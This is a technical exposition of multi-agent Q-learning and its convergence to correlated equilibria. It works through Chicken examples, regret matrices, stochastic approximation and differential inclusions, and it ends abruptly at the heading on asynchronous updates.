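# Convergence of Multi-Agent Q-Learning to Correlated Equilibria under Asynchronous Updates

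## What is a correlated equilibrium, and what does a Q-learner learn?

In multi-agent Q-learning, several agents act at the same time in a shared environment, and each learns from experience how much reward to expect from its actions. For the single-agent version, Watkins and Dayan showed in 1992 that the estimates converge to the correct values under mild conditions. This guarantee no longer holds with several learners, because each agent's rewards depend on what the others do, and the others keep changing their behaviour. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker targets that a group of learners provably approaches. One such target is the correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. It is a pattern of joint behaviour, possibly coordinated by a shared signal, from which no single agent gains by deviating. The proofs must also account for asynchronous updates, in which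 a learner revises an estimate only when play reaches the situation that the estimate describes.

### Stochastic games and Q-values

The agents play a stochastic game, a model that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. At each stage, the game is in one of finitely many states, and all agents observe the state $s$ and choose their actions simultaneously. The joint action $a$ is the list of their choices. The state and joint action determine agent $k$'s reward $u_k(s,a)$ and the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that the next state is $s'$. A stochastic game with one agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, and one with a single state is an ordinary game repeated forever.

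A reward $n$ stages away has weight $\rho^n$, where the discount factor $\rho$ is at least 0 and less than 1. In *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Hakami and Dehghan (2014) multiply the discounted sum by $1-\rho$. This puts the value on the same scale as a single-stage reward, so a reward of 5 at every stage has a value of 5.

A stationary policy $\pi$ chooses actions based only on the current state, and $\pi_s(a)$ is the probability it assigns to joint action $a$ in state $s$. In *Value-Set Iteration* (2025), a policy may depend on the whole history of play, and stationary policies are a special case. Most learning algorithms are designed to find stationary policies, which fit in a table with one row per state.

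The Q-value $Q_k(s,a)$ is the discounted reward that agent $k$ can expect when the agents play $a$ in state $s$ now and follow $\pi$ from the next stage on. It satisfies the Bellman equations:

$$V_k(s)=\sum_a \pi_s(a)\,Q_k(s,a),\qquad Q_k(s,a)=(1-\rho)\,u_k(s,a)+\rho\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k(s').$$

Here $V_k(s)$, the value of state $s$, is the average of the Q-values in that state under the policy. Each Q-value combines the immediate reward with the value of the next state.

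The table has an entry for every joint action, not just for each of agent $k$'s own actions. This makes it big (ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state). But it lets an agent look up what it would have earned by acting differently if the others' actions had stayed the same, and equilibrium conditions consist of such comparisons.

### Correlated equilibrium in the game of Chicken

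Leave states aside for a moment. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either dares or chickens out. The row driver's payoff comes first:

| | Chicken out | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken out | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, the agents randomise independently, if at all, and none can gain by changing only its own strategy. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other chickens out. In the mixed one, each driver dares with probability 1/3, so they crash one time in nine. Neither driver gains by changing strategy, because daring earns $7\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac{14}{3}$ on average and chickening out earns the same, $6\cdot\tfrac23+2\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac{14}{3}$.

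Suppose a referee draws one of the three cells without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only that driver's own action. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other heard "chicken out", so obeying yields 7 and disobeying yields 6. A driver who hears "chicken out" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either action, so obeying yields $(6+2)/2=4$ on average and daring yields $(7+0)/2=3.5$. Neither driver gains by disobeying, so the referee's draw is a correlated equilibrium. It gives each driver an average of $(6+2+7)/3=5$, compared with 14/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. No mixture of Nash equilibria gives both drivers this much, because their combined payoff is 9 in each pure equilibrium and 28/3 in the mixed one, compared with 10 under the referee's draw.

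The general condition needs no referee. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, define a correlated equilibrium as a distribution $z$ over joint actions such that, for every agent $k$ and every pair of its actions $i$ and $j$,

$$\sum_{a:\,a_k=i} z(a)\,\big[u_k(j,a_{-k})-u_k(i,a_{-k})\big]\le 0,$$

where $a_{-k}$ stands for the other agents' actions. The sum runs over the joint actions in which agent $k$ hears $i$, and it weighs up what $j$ would have earned instead. With a small tolerance $\eta>0$ on the right-hand side, the condition defines a correlated $\eta$-equilibrium. Each inequality is linear in $z$, so the correlated equilibria form a convex polytope, and a linear program finds one. Nash equilibria are fixed points and form a much less tractable set, which Hart and Mas-Colell do not expect simple adaptive procedures to reach in every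 game.

A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no agent gains by committing to one fixed action before it learns its recommended action. Every correlated equilibrium meets this condition, and in Chicken the two definitions are equivalent because each driver has only two actions.

### The regret matrix

Learners have no referee. What they have is a record of past play, and the regret matrix reads the equilibrium condition off that record. After $n$ stages of a repeated game, agent $k$'s entry for actions $i$ and $j$ is

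$$R^n_k(i,j)=\frac1n\sum_{t\le n:\;a^t_k=i}\big[u_k(j,a^t_{-k})-u_k(i,a^t_{-k})\big].$$

This is the average amount the agent would have gained by playing $j$ whenever it played $i$, with the others' actions unchanged. (Hart and Mas-Colell use "regret" only for the positive part of an entry, while Hakami and Dehghan allow it to be negative.) The average is over all stages, including those in which the agent played something else, so an action the agent rarely plays adds little regret, however bad it was.

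Let $z^n(a)$ be the fraction of stages in which the agents played $a$. Grouping the sum by joint action turns it into

$$R^n_k(i,j)=\sum_{a:\,a_k=i}z^n(a)\,\big[u_k(j,a_{-k})-u_k(i,a_{-k})\big],$$

which is the left-hand side of the equilibrium condition with $z^n$ in place of $z$. So "no agent has a positive entry in its matrix" and "the record of play is a correlated equilibrium" are the same statement. The words "no agent" matter, since one agent's lack of regret implies nothing about the others. Hart and Mas-Colell prove the version in the limit: all regrets end up at or below $\eta$ if and only if the frequencies $z^n$ converge to the set of correlated $\eta$-equilibria, and $\eta=0$ is allowed.

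Suppose the three safe cells of Chicken appear equally often in the record. A driver's entry for replacing "dare" by "chicken out" is $(6-7)/3=-1/3$, and the entry for the opposite switch is $[(7-6)+(0-2)]/3=-1/3$. Neither is positive, so this record is a correlated equilibrium. If the drivers had instead tossed independent coins, so that all four cells appeared equally often, the entry for replacing "dare" by "chicken out" would be $[(6-7)+(2-0)]/4=+1/4$. Both drivers would regret daring, so that record is not a correlated equilibrium.

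### When the state changes

In a stochastic game each state has its own distribution over joint actions, and Q-values take the place of payoffs. Hakami and Dehghan call a policy $\pi$ a stationary correlated equilibrium if, for every state $s$, every agent $k$ and every pair of its actions $i$ and $j$,

$$\sum_{a:\,a_k=i}\pi_s(a)\,\big[Q_k(s,(j,a_{-k}))-Q_k(s,(i,a_{-k}))\big]\le 0.$$

One can picture a separate auxiliary game in each state, with the Q-values as its payoffs. The condition covers only single acts of disobedience, after which the agent obeys again. This is enough because of the one-shot deviation principle, a standard result about Markov decision processes, which says that an agent that cannot gain by disobeying once cannot gain by any longer plan of disobedience.

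The definition is circular. The Q-values come from the Bellman equations, which contain $\pi$, so the policy has to be an equilibrium of a game whose payoffs depend on that policy. This is harmless with a single state, because the future value is the same after every joint action and cancels out of the bracket, but with more states it need not cancel.

Here is a small example. Two drivers play Chicken repeatedly with $\rho=1/2$ until they crash, and after a crash both get 0 for ever. Consider policies that recommend mutual chickening out with probability $p$ and each of the two one-sided outcomes with probability $(1-p)/2$. Obedient drivers never crash, so the game is worth $V=6p+4.5(1-p)=4.5+1.5p$ to each of them. A driver who hears "chicken out" and dares anyway gains 1/2 if the other gives way. If the other dares, the disobedient driver forgoes $1+V/2$ and gets nothing. Weighing the two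 cases by their probabilities, obedience is best when

$$p\le(1-p)\,(1+V/2).$$

If $V$ is fixed at 5, its value under the policy that puts probability one third on each safe cell, the condition is the linear inequality $p\le 7/9$, or about 0.778. If $V$ instead changes with $p$, as the definition requires, the condition becomes $3p^2+14p-13\le 0$, which allows $p$ up to about 0.794. A policy with $p=0.79$ is therefore a stationary correlated equilibrium, although it is not an equilibrium of the Q-values that the one-third policy produces. Because $V$ depends on the policy, the inequalities are no longer linear in the policy and no longer define a polytope.

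Every finite discounted game has a stationary correlated equilibrium. Fink and Takahashi proved in 1964 that every such game has a stationary Nash equilibrium, as Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang recount in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2022). A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the agents randomise independently.

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that even approximating a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard with two players and a discount factor of 1/2. (PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, typically by a fixed-point argument, but for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm.) The proof relies on games in which the players take turns, where finding a coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium. In *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in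 Markov Games*, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) showed that the problem is just as hard when one player controls all the transitions and the coarse equilibria do not reduce to Nash equilibria. They conclude that the problem's fixed-point character is intrinsic. The difficulty comes from requiring stationarity, as Farina and colleagues list efficient algorithms for policies that may vary with time or history.

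Every stationary correlated equilibrium is also a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, so the first is at least as hard to find as the second. Unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, no learning procedure gets close to a stationary correlated equilibrium in every stochastic game within a polynomial number of steps. A general convergence theorem can still describe the limit, but it can't guarantee that learning approaches it that quickly.

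### The Q-learning update

A Q-learner does not know the transition probabilities, so it cannot solve the Bellman equations directly. It learns from single transitions. When the agents have played $a$ in state $s$, agent $k$ collects its reward, sees the next state $s'$, and revises one entry of its table:

$$Q_k(s,a)\leftarrow Q_k(s,a)+\alpha\big(\nu(s,a)\big)\Big[(1-\rho)\,u_k(s,a)+\rho\,V_k(s')-Q_k(s,a)\Big].$$

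The bracket is the gap between the value estimated from this one transition and the value already in the table. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap the learner closes. It shrinks as the local clock $\nu(s,a)$ advances, and this clock counts only the updates to that entry. For example, with steps of $1/n$, an entry first updated at stage 10,000 closes the whole gap on its local clock, whereas it would close only a ten-thousandth of the gap on a clock shared by all entries.

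In single-agent Q-learning, the term $V(s')$ is the largest entry at $s'$, because the agent can pick its best action there. In a game, no agent controls the whole joint action, so the learner has to average the entries at $s'$ over some policy. A major difference between multi-agent algorithms is where that policy comes from.

The update is inherently asynchronous. As Ozdaglar and colleagues explain, the observed move to $s'$ is a sample from the transition probabilities of the pair $(s,a)$ only, so the agent has no sample for updating the rest of the table. The agent also cannot choose which entry to update next, because the next state is random and the other agents choose their parts of $a$. Some entries may get thousands of updates while others get only a few.

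Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that a single learner's table converges with probability one to the optimal Q-values if every entry receives infinitely many updates, and if each entry's step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The updates need not follow a regular order. The proof relies on discounting to shrink the errors. If no entry is off by more than $D$, the updates push every error towards $\rho D$ or less, and the argument then repeats from the smaller bound.

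It also assumes that there are fixed values to converge to. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the standard result requires stationary rewards and transitions, and that several agents learning at once violate this requirement. Suppose a driver in repeated Chicken keeps one value for daring and one for chickening out. Daring is worth 7 while the opponent always gives way, but only 3.5 once the opponent has learned to dare half the time, even though the payoffs have not changed. Treating the other agents as part of the environment is therefore correct only while their policies stay fixed. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) says the literature often blurs the distinction between agents with fixed policies and agents that learn.

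A joint-action table removes part of the problem, because the immediate reward for "I dare, the other gives way" is 7 however often the opponent gives way. But in a game with several states, the entry also includes $V_k(s')$, which depends on how everyone will behave at $s'$, so the entry drifts as the players learn.

### Four results that go by the name of convergence

Authors use the word "convergence" for results of quite different strength.

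- Q-values converge to a point when the entries of the table settle on fixed numbers, as in Tsitsiklis's theorem. This need not settle what the agents do. In repeated Chicken both drivers can have exactly correct joint-action tables and still not know who will give way.
- Policies converge to a point when each agent's rule for choosing actions settles. Bowling and Veloso proposed in 2002, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* recounts, that a learning algorithm should do this when all agents use it, and should also find a best response whenever the others have settled. Agents whose algorithm has both properties end up at a Nash equilibrium.
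- The frequency of joint play converges to a set when the distance between $z^n$ and, say, the set of correlated equilibria goes to zero. Hart and Mas-Colell prove a theorem of this kind for regret matching, a rule by which agents switch actions in proportion to their regrets, and they stress that $z^n$ need not approach any single member of the set. Behaviour need not settle either. Two drivers who take turns daring produce frequencies of one half on each one-sided outcome. That is a correlated equilibrium worth 4.5 to each, and neither driver ever stops switching.
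- Play converges to a neighbourhood of a set when some error remains for good. The usual cause is exploration: an agent that picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$ never quite plays an equilibrium. If regret-matching agents tremble in this way, Hart and Mas-Colell note, the frequencies converge to the correlated $\eta$-equilibria for some $\eta$ that vanishes with the tremble. The theorem of Hakami and Dehghan for their constrained no-regret Q-learning (CNRQ) also ends in a small neighbourhood.

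Ozdaglar and colleagues report an explicit bound for one kind of learner in two-player zero-sum stochastic games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. With exploration probability $\epsilon$ and discount factor $\rho$, the long-run error in the Q-values is at most $\epsilon D(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)^2$, where $D$ is the sum of the two players' largest rewards divided by $1-\rho$. If rewards have size at most 1, $\rho=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound is 38. The theorem doesn't scale Q-values by $1-\rho$, so they lie between $-10$ and 10. No two of them can differ by more than 20, so the bound is uninformative. Getting it below 1 requires an exploration probability under about 0.00026. The real error may well be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

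### What each learner observes

Convergence results also differ in what information they assume an agent has. An uncoupled learner uses its own rewards and the others' observed actions, but not the others' rewards. This is enough to fill in a regret matrix, which compares the agent's payoffs from two of its actions, $i$ and $j$, against the same opposing play. In a stochastic game, an agent that played $i$ can get the payoff for $j$ from its joint-action table by looking up the entry for $j$ with the others' actions unchanged, as CNRQ does.

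A payoff-only learner sees the state, its own actions and its own rewards. Ozdaglar and colleagues call this case "radically uncoupled" and point out that such an agent may not know it has an opponent. Because it never learns which joint action occurred, it can't keep a joint-action table and has to estimate its regrets indirectly. Hart and Mas-Colell sketch how to do this in a repeated game. To estimate what action $j$ would have earned in the stages when it played $i$, the agent takes its rewards from the stages when it played $j$ and multiplies each by its probability of choosing $i$ at that stage divided by its probability of choosing $j$.

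In repeated games, payoff information alone still suffices for correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, present a payoff-only rule under which every limit point of the frequencies of play is a correlated equilibrium. In stochastic games, payoff-only dynamics tend to come with restrictions on the rewards. For example, *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) addresses games in which the agents' interests are either directly opposed or identical, and uses Nash equilibrium as its solution concept.

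## How does a differential inclusion describe a random learning process?

Q-learning updates and running averages have the same form: each moves an estimate part of the way towards a new, noisy observation. For example, an average payoff changes at stage $n+1$ by $1/(n+1)$ times the gap between the new payoff and the old average. An iteration of this kind is called a stochastic approximation, and its general form is

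$$x_{n+1}=x_n+\alpha_{n+1}\,\big[F(x_n)+\xi_{n+1}\big].$$

The vector $x_n$ holds all the estimates after $n$ updates, and $\alpha_{n+1}$ is the step size. The mean field $F(x)$ is the average direction of movement from $x$. The noise $\xi_{n+1}$ is the random remainder, which has mean zero given everything that happened earlier.

In 1977 Lennart Ljung proposed studying such an iteration through the ordinary differential equation $dx/dt=F(x)$, which is now called the ODE method. *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Differential Inclusions* (Perkins and Leslie, 2011) extends this method to entries that update at different rates. In what follows, every entry updates at every stage.

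### Why shrinking steps remove the noise

To compare the iteration with a differential equation, we assign update $n$ the time $t_n=\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_n$, so that time advances by the step size at each update. The interpolated path joins consecutive points $(t_n, x_n)$ with straight lines.

With steps of $1/n$, the time elapsed by stage $n$ is roughly $\ln n$, so each unit of time contains more updates than the last. The unit that starts at stage 10,000 contains about 17,000 updates. Their step sizes add up to 1, so the mean field has as much effect as in any other unit, but the noise terms largely cancel. If the noise terms are uncorrelated and have standard deviation 1, their weighted sum has variance $\sum 1/i^2\approx 0.00006$, or a standard deviation of about 0.008. In the unit that starts at stage 1,000,000, the standard deviation is about 0.0008. The path therefore follows $dx/dt=F(x)$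 more closely in later units.

The step sizes have to satisfy $\sum_n\alpha_n=\infty$ and $\alpha_n\to0$. If the sum were finite, the clock would stop, and the estimates might stall before they got anywhere. If the steps did not shrink, the noise would keep shaking the estimates for ever. The requirement on the noise is the Kushner–Clark condition: for every length of time $T$,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\;\max_{n<k\le m(t_n+T)}\;\Big\|\sum_{i=n}^{k-1}\alpha_{i+1}\,\xi_{i+1}\Big\|=0,$$

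where $m(t)$ is the last update that happens by time $t$. In words, the furthest that accumulated noise can push the estimate within a window of fixed length goes to zero as the window moves later.

*Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2005) lists conditions that guarantee this with probability one. It is enough that the noise has bounded variance and the squared step sizes have a finite sum, or that the noise itself is bounded and $\alpha_n\log n\to0$. The second option allows step sizes of $1/\sqrt n$, which Tsitsiklis's theorem for a single Q-learner excludes because their squares have an infinite sum.

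The iterates must also stay bounded. Paul, Shenoy and Mahindrakar (2026), in *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions under Biased Perturbations*, call this requirement nontrivial and mention that a standard way to enforce it is to project each iterate back onto a compact convex set. Tabular learners with bounded rewards rarely need this projection. An average of bounded payoffs is bounded, and a Q-learning update with a step of at most 1 replaces an entry by a weighted average of the old entry, a reward and a value computed from the table.

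### Why games need a set of velocities

An ordinary mean field assigns one velocity to each point, but best responses jump at ties. In fictitious play, each agent plays a best response to the frequencies of the others' past actions. Suppose a driver in Chicken has seen the other driver give way in a fraction $q$ of the stages. Daring then has an expected payoff of $7q$ and chickening out has one of $6q+2(1-q)$, so the best response switches from chickening out to daring as $q$ rises past $2/3$.

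Let $x$ be the fraction of stages in which the first driver has dared. It moves with velocity $1-x$ when $q>2/3$ and $-x$ when $q<2/3$. When $q=2/3$, the driver is indifferent and may mix the two actions in any proportion, so every velocity in $[-x,\,1-x]$ is possible.

Ties are not the only difficulty, because an agent also can't say what its opponents will do. Suppose the driver dares with probability 1/2, and let $x$ now stand for the driver's average payoff. The expected payoff at the next stage is 6.5 if the other driver gives way, 1 if the other dares, and something in between if the other randomises. All that the first driver can write down is

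$$\frac{dx}{dt}\in[\,1-x,\;6.5-x\,].$$

This is a differential inclusion, a differential equation whose right-hand side is a set of allowed velocities. The interval covers every mixture the opponent might use, including mixtures that change between stages in response to the history of play. The only restriction is that the two drivers randomise independently at each stage, given that history. Anything proved about all solutions of the inclusion then holds against every opponent. *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions, Part II* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2006) calls differential inclusions "unavoidable" in such one-sided problems.

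### From the noisy path to its limit set

The 2005 theory of Benaïm and colleagues places three conditions on the set-valued mean field $F$:

- Its graph is closed. If $x_k\to x$ and $v_k\to v$, and each velocity $v_k$ is allowed at $x_k$, then $v$ is allowed at $x$.
- Each set $F(x)$ is non-empty, compact and convex.
- Velocities grow at most linearly: for some constant $c$, every $v\in F(x)$ satisfies $\|v\|\le c(1+\|x\|)$. This rules out equations such as $dx/dt=x^2$, whose solutions can reach infinity in finite time.

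A solution is an absolutely continuous path whose velocity lies in $F(x(t))$ at almost every time $t$, so it may have corners. The three conditions guarantee at least one solution from every starting point, and there are often several.

The interpolated path is usually not a solution, because it contains noise and because it keeps its velocity from $x_n$ until it reaches $x_{n+1}$, by which time that velocity may no longer be allowed. Benaïm and colleagues therefore define a perturbed solution as a path $y$ with velocity $dy/dt=v(t)+U(t)$, where $v$ and $U$ meet two conditions. The integral of $U$ over any window of fixed length must tend to zero as the window moves later, and $v(t)$ must lie within $\delta(t)$ of a velocity allowed at some point within $\delta(t)$ of $y(t)$, where $\delta(t)\to0$. If the iterates are bounded and the Kushner–Clark condition holds, the interpolated path is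 a perturbed solution.

The next step is to show that every bounded perturbed solution is an asymptotic pseudo-trajectory, which means that for every $T$,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\;\inf_{x:\,x(0)=y(t)}\;\sup_{0\le s\le T}\|y(t+s)-x(s)\|=0,$$

where $x$ ranges over the solutions that start at $y(t)$. So from any late enough moment, some solution stays close to the path for the next $T$ units of time. It may be a different solution for each $t$, and the path need not stay near any one of them for ever.

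The proof takes stretches of the path from later and later times. These stretches and their speeds are bounded, so some subsequence converges to a limiting path. The averages of the velocities also converge, although the velocities need not, since they may flip back and forth faster and faster. An average of allowed velocities is allowed because the set of allowed velocities at each point is convex, and it remains allowed at the limiting point because the graph is closed. The limiting path therefore solves the differential inclusion.

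The last step is to describe the limit set, which consists of the points that the path approaches again and again. Benaïm and colleagues prove that this set is internally chain transitive. This means that it is compact and that one can travel between any two of its points by following solutions inside the set and making finitely many jumps. This must be possible however small the jumps are required to be and however long the stretches between them. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still bases its convergence argument on these two notions.

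If the inclusion has a global attractor $A$, a compact set that solutions from any bounded region approach uniformly, then the iterates converge to $A$. The limit set is internally chain transitive and therefore invariant, so each point $p$ in it lies on a solution that has stayed inside the limit set for its whole past. At a time $t$ before reaching $p$, this solution was in the same bounded set. It then had time $t$ to approach $A$, so $p$ must be very close to $A$ when $t$ is large. Since $t$ can be arbitrarily large, $p$ lies in $A$.

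This argument uses only invariance. Chain transitivity narrows the possible limits further when the process could settle in several places, as in Benaïm and colleagues' example of a coordination game between two agents with two actions each. Chicken has the same best-response structure once one driver's actions are relabelled. The global attractor for fictitious play consists of the three Nash equilibria and two line segments that join the mixed equilibrium to the pure ones. Solutions move along these segments away from the mixed equilibrium and never back, so a path with small jumps cannot return from a pure equilibrium to the mixed one. Only the three equilibria themselves are therefore internally chain transitive, and each driver's frequency of daring must converge to its value at one of them.

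### A Lyapunov function must fall for every allowed velocity

Solving an inclusion is rarely practical. The usual alternative is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity $W(x)$ that falls along every solution until it reaches a target set $\Lambda$. If $W$ is differentiable, it is enough to check that

$$\nabla W(x)\cdot v<0\qquad\text{for every }x\notin\Lambda\text{ and every }v\in F(x).$$

Suppose also that $\Lambda$ is compact, that $W$ is zero on $\Lambda$ and positive elsewhere, and that solutions cannot leave some bounded open region around $\Lambda$. Then $\Lambda$ contains an attractor, and every solution that starts in that region converges to it.

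The argument depends on the words "every $v$". Cortés (2009), in *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems*, calls a property weak if at least one solution from each starting point has it, and strong if every solution does. His stability theorem requires the largest rate of change of $W$ over all allowed velocities to be negative.

The driver who dares half the time shows why. Suppose this driver hopes for an average payoff of at least 5, and let $W(x)=\max(0,5-x)^2$ measure the shortfall. At $x=4$, the velocity is 2.5 if the other driver gives way and $-3$ if the other dares. $W$ falls in the first case and rises in the second, so there is no guarantee. With a target of 1, $W(x)=\max(0,1-x)^2$. Whenever $x<1$, every allowed velocity is at least $1-x$, and so

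$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-2(1-x)\,v\le-2(1-x)^2=-2W.$$

The shortfall shrinks to zero whatever the other driver does. The proof for regret matching uses the same argument, with the agent's regrets in place of its payoff.

Some useful Lyapunov functions $W$ are not constant on the target set $\Lambda$. Benaïm and colleagues cover these too, provided that the values of $W$ on $\Lambda$ contain no interval. Without this condition, small disturbances could push the path along $\Lambda$ through a continuous range of values of $W$, even though $W$ decreases outside $\Lambda$.

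### One example from start to finish

The simplest mean field with a jump pushes an estimate towards zero at constant speed. Consider

$$x_{n+1}=x_n+\frac{1}{n+1}\,\big[-s_n+\xi_{n+1}\big],$$

where $s_n$ is 1 if $x_n>0$, $-1$ if $x_n<0$, and any number in $[-1,1]$ if $x_n=0$. Let the noise $\xi_{n+1}$ be $+2$ or $-2$ according to a fair coin. When $x_n$ is positive, the bracket is then $+1$ or $-3$ with equal probability, so half of the updates go the wrong way.

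The weighted noise term $\xi_i/i$ has variance $4/i^2$. These variances have a finite sum, so by a standard theorem the series $\sum\xi_i/i$ converges with probability one. The sum of its terms between any two sufficiently late stages is therefore arbitrarily small, which gives the Kushner–Clark condition. The iterates are also bounded, because the drift always points towards zero, a step across zero overshoots by at most 3, and between crossings only the weighted noise, whose sums are bounded, can move $x_n$ away from zero.

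The mean field $F$ allows only the velocity $-1$ at positive points and only $1$ at negative points. At zero it allows every velocity from $-1$ to $1$, so $F(0)=[-1,1]$. The values of $F$ are non-empty, compact and convex, and no speed exceeds 1. Its graph is closed because $F(0)$ includes both $-1$ and $1$, the limits of the velocities on either side of zero.

A solution that starts at $x_0>0$ is $x(t)=x_0-t$ until time $x_0$, and zero afterwards. It cannot leave zero, because the only velocity allowed is $-1$ at positive points and $+1$ at negative points. Solutions that start below zero behave symmetrically. The function $W(x)=x^2$ changes at rate $2xv=-2|x|$ for the single velocity $v$ allowed at each $x\ne0$, so $W$ decreases everywhere outside zero. Hence $\{0\}$ is the global attractor and contains the limit set of the iteration, so $x_n\to0$ with probability one.

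Near zero, the iteration has drift $+1$ on one side and $-1$ on the other, and it keeps crossing zero without settling. Its average drift over many updates is close to 0, and the inclusion represents this average by the velocity 0, which lies in the interval $[-1,1]$.

Changing $F(0)$ shows what the conditions on $F$ are for. Suppose first that $F(0)=\{-1,1\}$. The graph is still closed but the value is no longer convex, and now no solution starts at zero. A path that stayed there would need velocity 0, and a path that left would have to move against the drift. The iteration still converges to zero, so it has a limit that the inclusion cannot describe. Suppose instead that $F(0)=\{1\}$. The value is convex, but the graph isn't closed, because the velocity is $-1$ at points arbitrarily close to zero on the right. Cortés shows that no solution starts at zero in this case either. (The choice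 $F(0)=\{0\}$ does allow a solution from zero, but only because the resting velocity happens to be the one chosen.)

The standard remedy, due to Aleksei Filippov, is to replace the velocity at each jump with the convex hull of the velocities at nearby points. This can add solutions. If the velocity is $+1$ to the right of zero and $-1$ to the left, the resulting inclusion has a solution that stays at zero forever, although the slightest disturbance would push it away. The limit theorem may therefore fail to rule out outcomes that noise would prevent in practice.

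### No rate, and often no single limit point

The theorem describes what happens as $n\to\infty$ but does not give a number of updates after which the estimates are close. In the example, a solution of the inclusion takes time 5 to reach zero from $x=5$ and time 10 from $x=10$. Without noise, and with steps of $1, 1/2, 1/3$ and so on, reaching zero takes 83 updates from $x=5$ and 12,367 from $x=10$. Noise adds a delay that the Kushner–Clark condition does not bound.

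The inclusion sometimes suggests a rate of convergence. Benaïm and colleagues point out that with steps of $1/n$, stage $n$ comes at time $\ln n$, so a quantity that decays like $e^{-t}$ along solutions decays like $1/n$ in the number of stages. For the squared distance to a target set, this matches the $1/\sqrt n$ bound on the expected distance that David Blackwell proved directly in 1956. But decay along solutions doesn't prove a bound for the random process, because the noise has to be controlled separately.

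*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) surveys how to bound the error after finitely many updates when $F(x)=G(x)-x$ and $G$ is a contraction, a map that brings any two points closer by at least a fixed factor. The method is to build a smooth Lyapunov function and bound its expected decrease at each update. If the step size is $c/n$ with $c$ large enough, the mean squared error is at most of order $1/n$. Best-response maps are discontinuous, so they are not contractions. For set-valued mean fields, *Stochastic Approximation with Discontinuous Dynamics, Differential Inclusions, and Applications* (Nguyen and Yin, 2021) obtains rates of convergence, but only under additional regularity assumptions on the map.

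Convergence to a set does not imply convergence to a point. For the inclusion $dx/dt\in[1-x,\,6.5-x]$, the global attractor is the whole interval $[1,6.5]$. If an opponent alternates between giving way and daring, in blocks that each last twice as long as the one before, the driver's average payoff oscillates forever, which is consistent with the theorem. When an inclusion has several separate attractors, the theorem also doesn't determine which one a particular run will approach. *Stochastic approximations of set-valued dynamical systems* (2009) studies when the process converges to a given attractor with positive probability.

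Persistent errors enlarge the attractor. Paul and colleagues allow a bias of size up to $\beta$ in each update, which adds a ball of radius $\beta$ to every set of velocities. For example, the attractor of $dx/dt\in-x+[-\beta,\beta]$ is the interval $[-\beta,\beta]$ rather than the single point 0. Under a stability condition, they prove that the iterates end up within any chosen distance of the original attractor if the bias is small enough.

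The theorem covers only the quantities in the vector $x$. Suppose two drivers use fictitious play in Chicken, start from identical records and break ties in the same way. They then always choose the same action, and each driver's frequency of daring converges to 1/3, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium. But they crash in a third of the stages and both give way in the rest, so each earns 4 on average instead of the equilibrium payoff of 14/3. The regret for having dared instead of giving way tends to $\tfrac13(2-0)=\tfrac23$, so the joint record does not approach a correlated equilibrium. To prove convergence to correlated equilibria, one has to track the regrets or the joint frequencies that determine them.

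## What changes when each value is updated only when it is visited?

A Q-learner updates one entry of its table at a time, so each step changes a single coordinate instead of moving the whole table in the direction $F(x_n)$. How often each entry is updated depends on play. If some entries are updated much more often than others, the average movement can point in a different direction from $F(x_n)$, and the process may converge to a different point or fail to converge.

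### The iteration with local clocks

Let $I_{n+1}$ be the set of entries that the learner updates at stage $n+1$, and let $\nu_{n+1}(i)$ be the reading of entry $i$'s local clock after that stage. Perkins and Leslie study the iteration

$$x_{n+1}(i)=x_n(i)+\alpha\big(\nu_{n+1}(i)\big)\big[F_i(x_n)+\xi_{n+1}(i)+b_{n+1}(i)\big]\qquad\text{for } i\in I_{n+1},$$

where all other entries keep their values. As before, $\xi$ is noise with mean zero. The extra term $b$ is a bias that vanishes over time.

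Local clocks reduce the imbalance by themselves. Suppose play visits an entry in a fraction $p$ of the stages and the step sizes are $\alpha(n)=n^{-a}$. After $n$ stages the entry has been updated about $pn$ times, so its average movement per stage is $p\,(pn)^{-a}=p^{1-a}n^{-a}$ times its velocity. With $a=1$ the frequency $p$ cancels, because the steps are larger in proportion to how rare the updates are. With a smaller $a$ it cancels only partly. With a global clock, where the step size depends on $n$ alone, it doesn't cancel at all. The table gives the ratio of a rare entry's speed to a frequent entry's speed.

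| Step sizes | Visits 3 to 1 | Visits 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Global clock | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Local clocks, $n^{-0.6}$ | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Local clocks, $1/n$ | 1 | 1 |

The perfect balance in the last row holds only if the visit frequencies converge. An entry that received a quarter of all visits so far, but half of the recent ones, currently moves at twice the balanced speed. When agents keep changing their behaviour, this imbalance can recur indefinitely.

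### Borkar's equation with an unknown matrix

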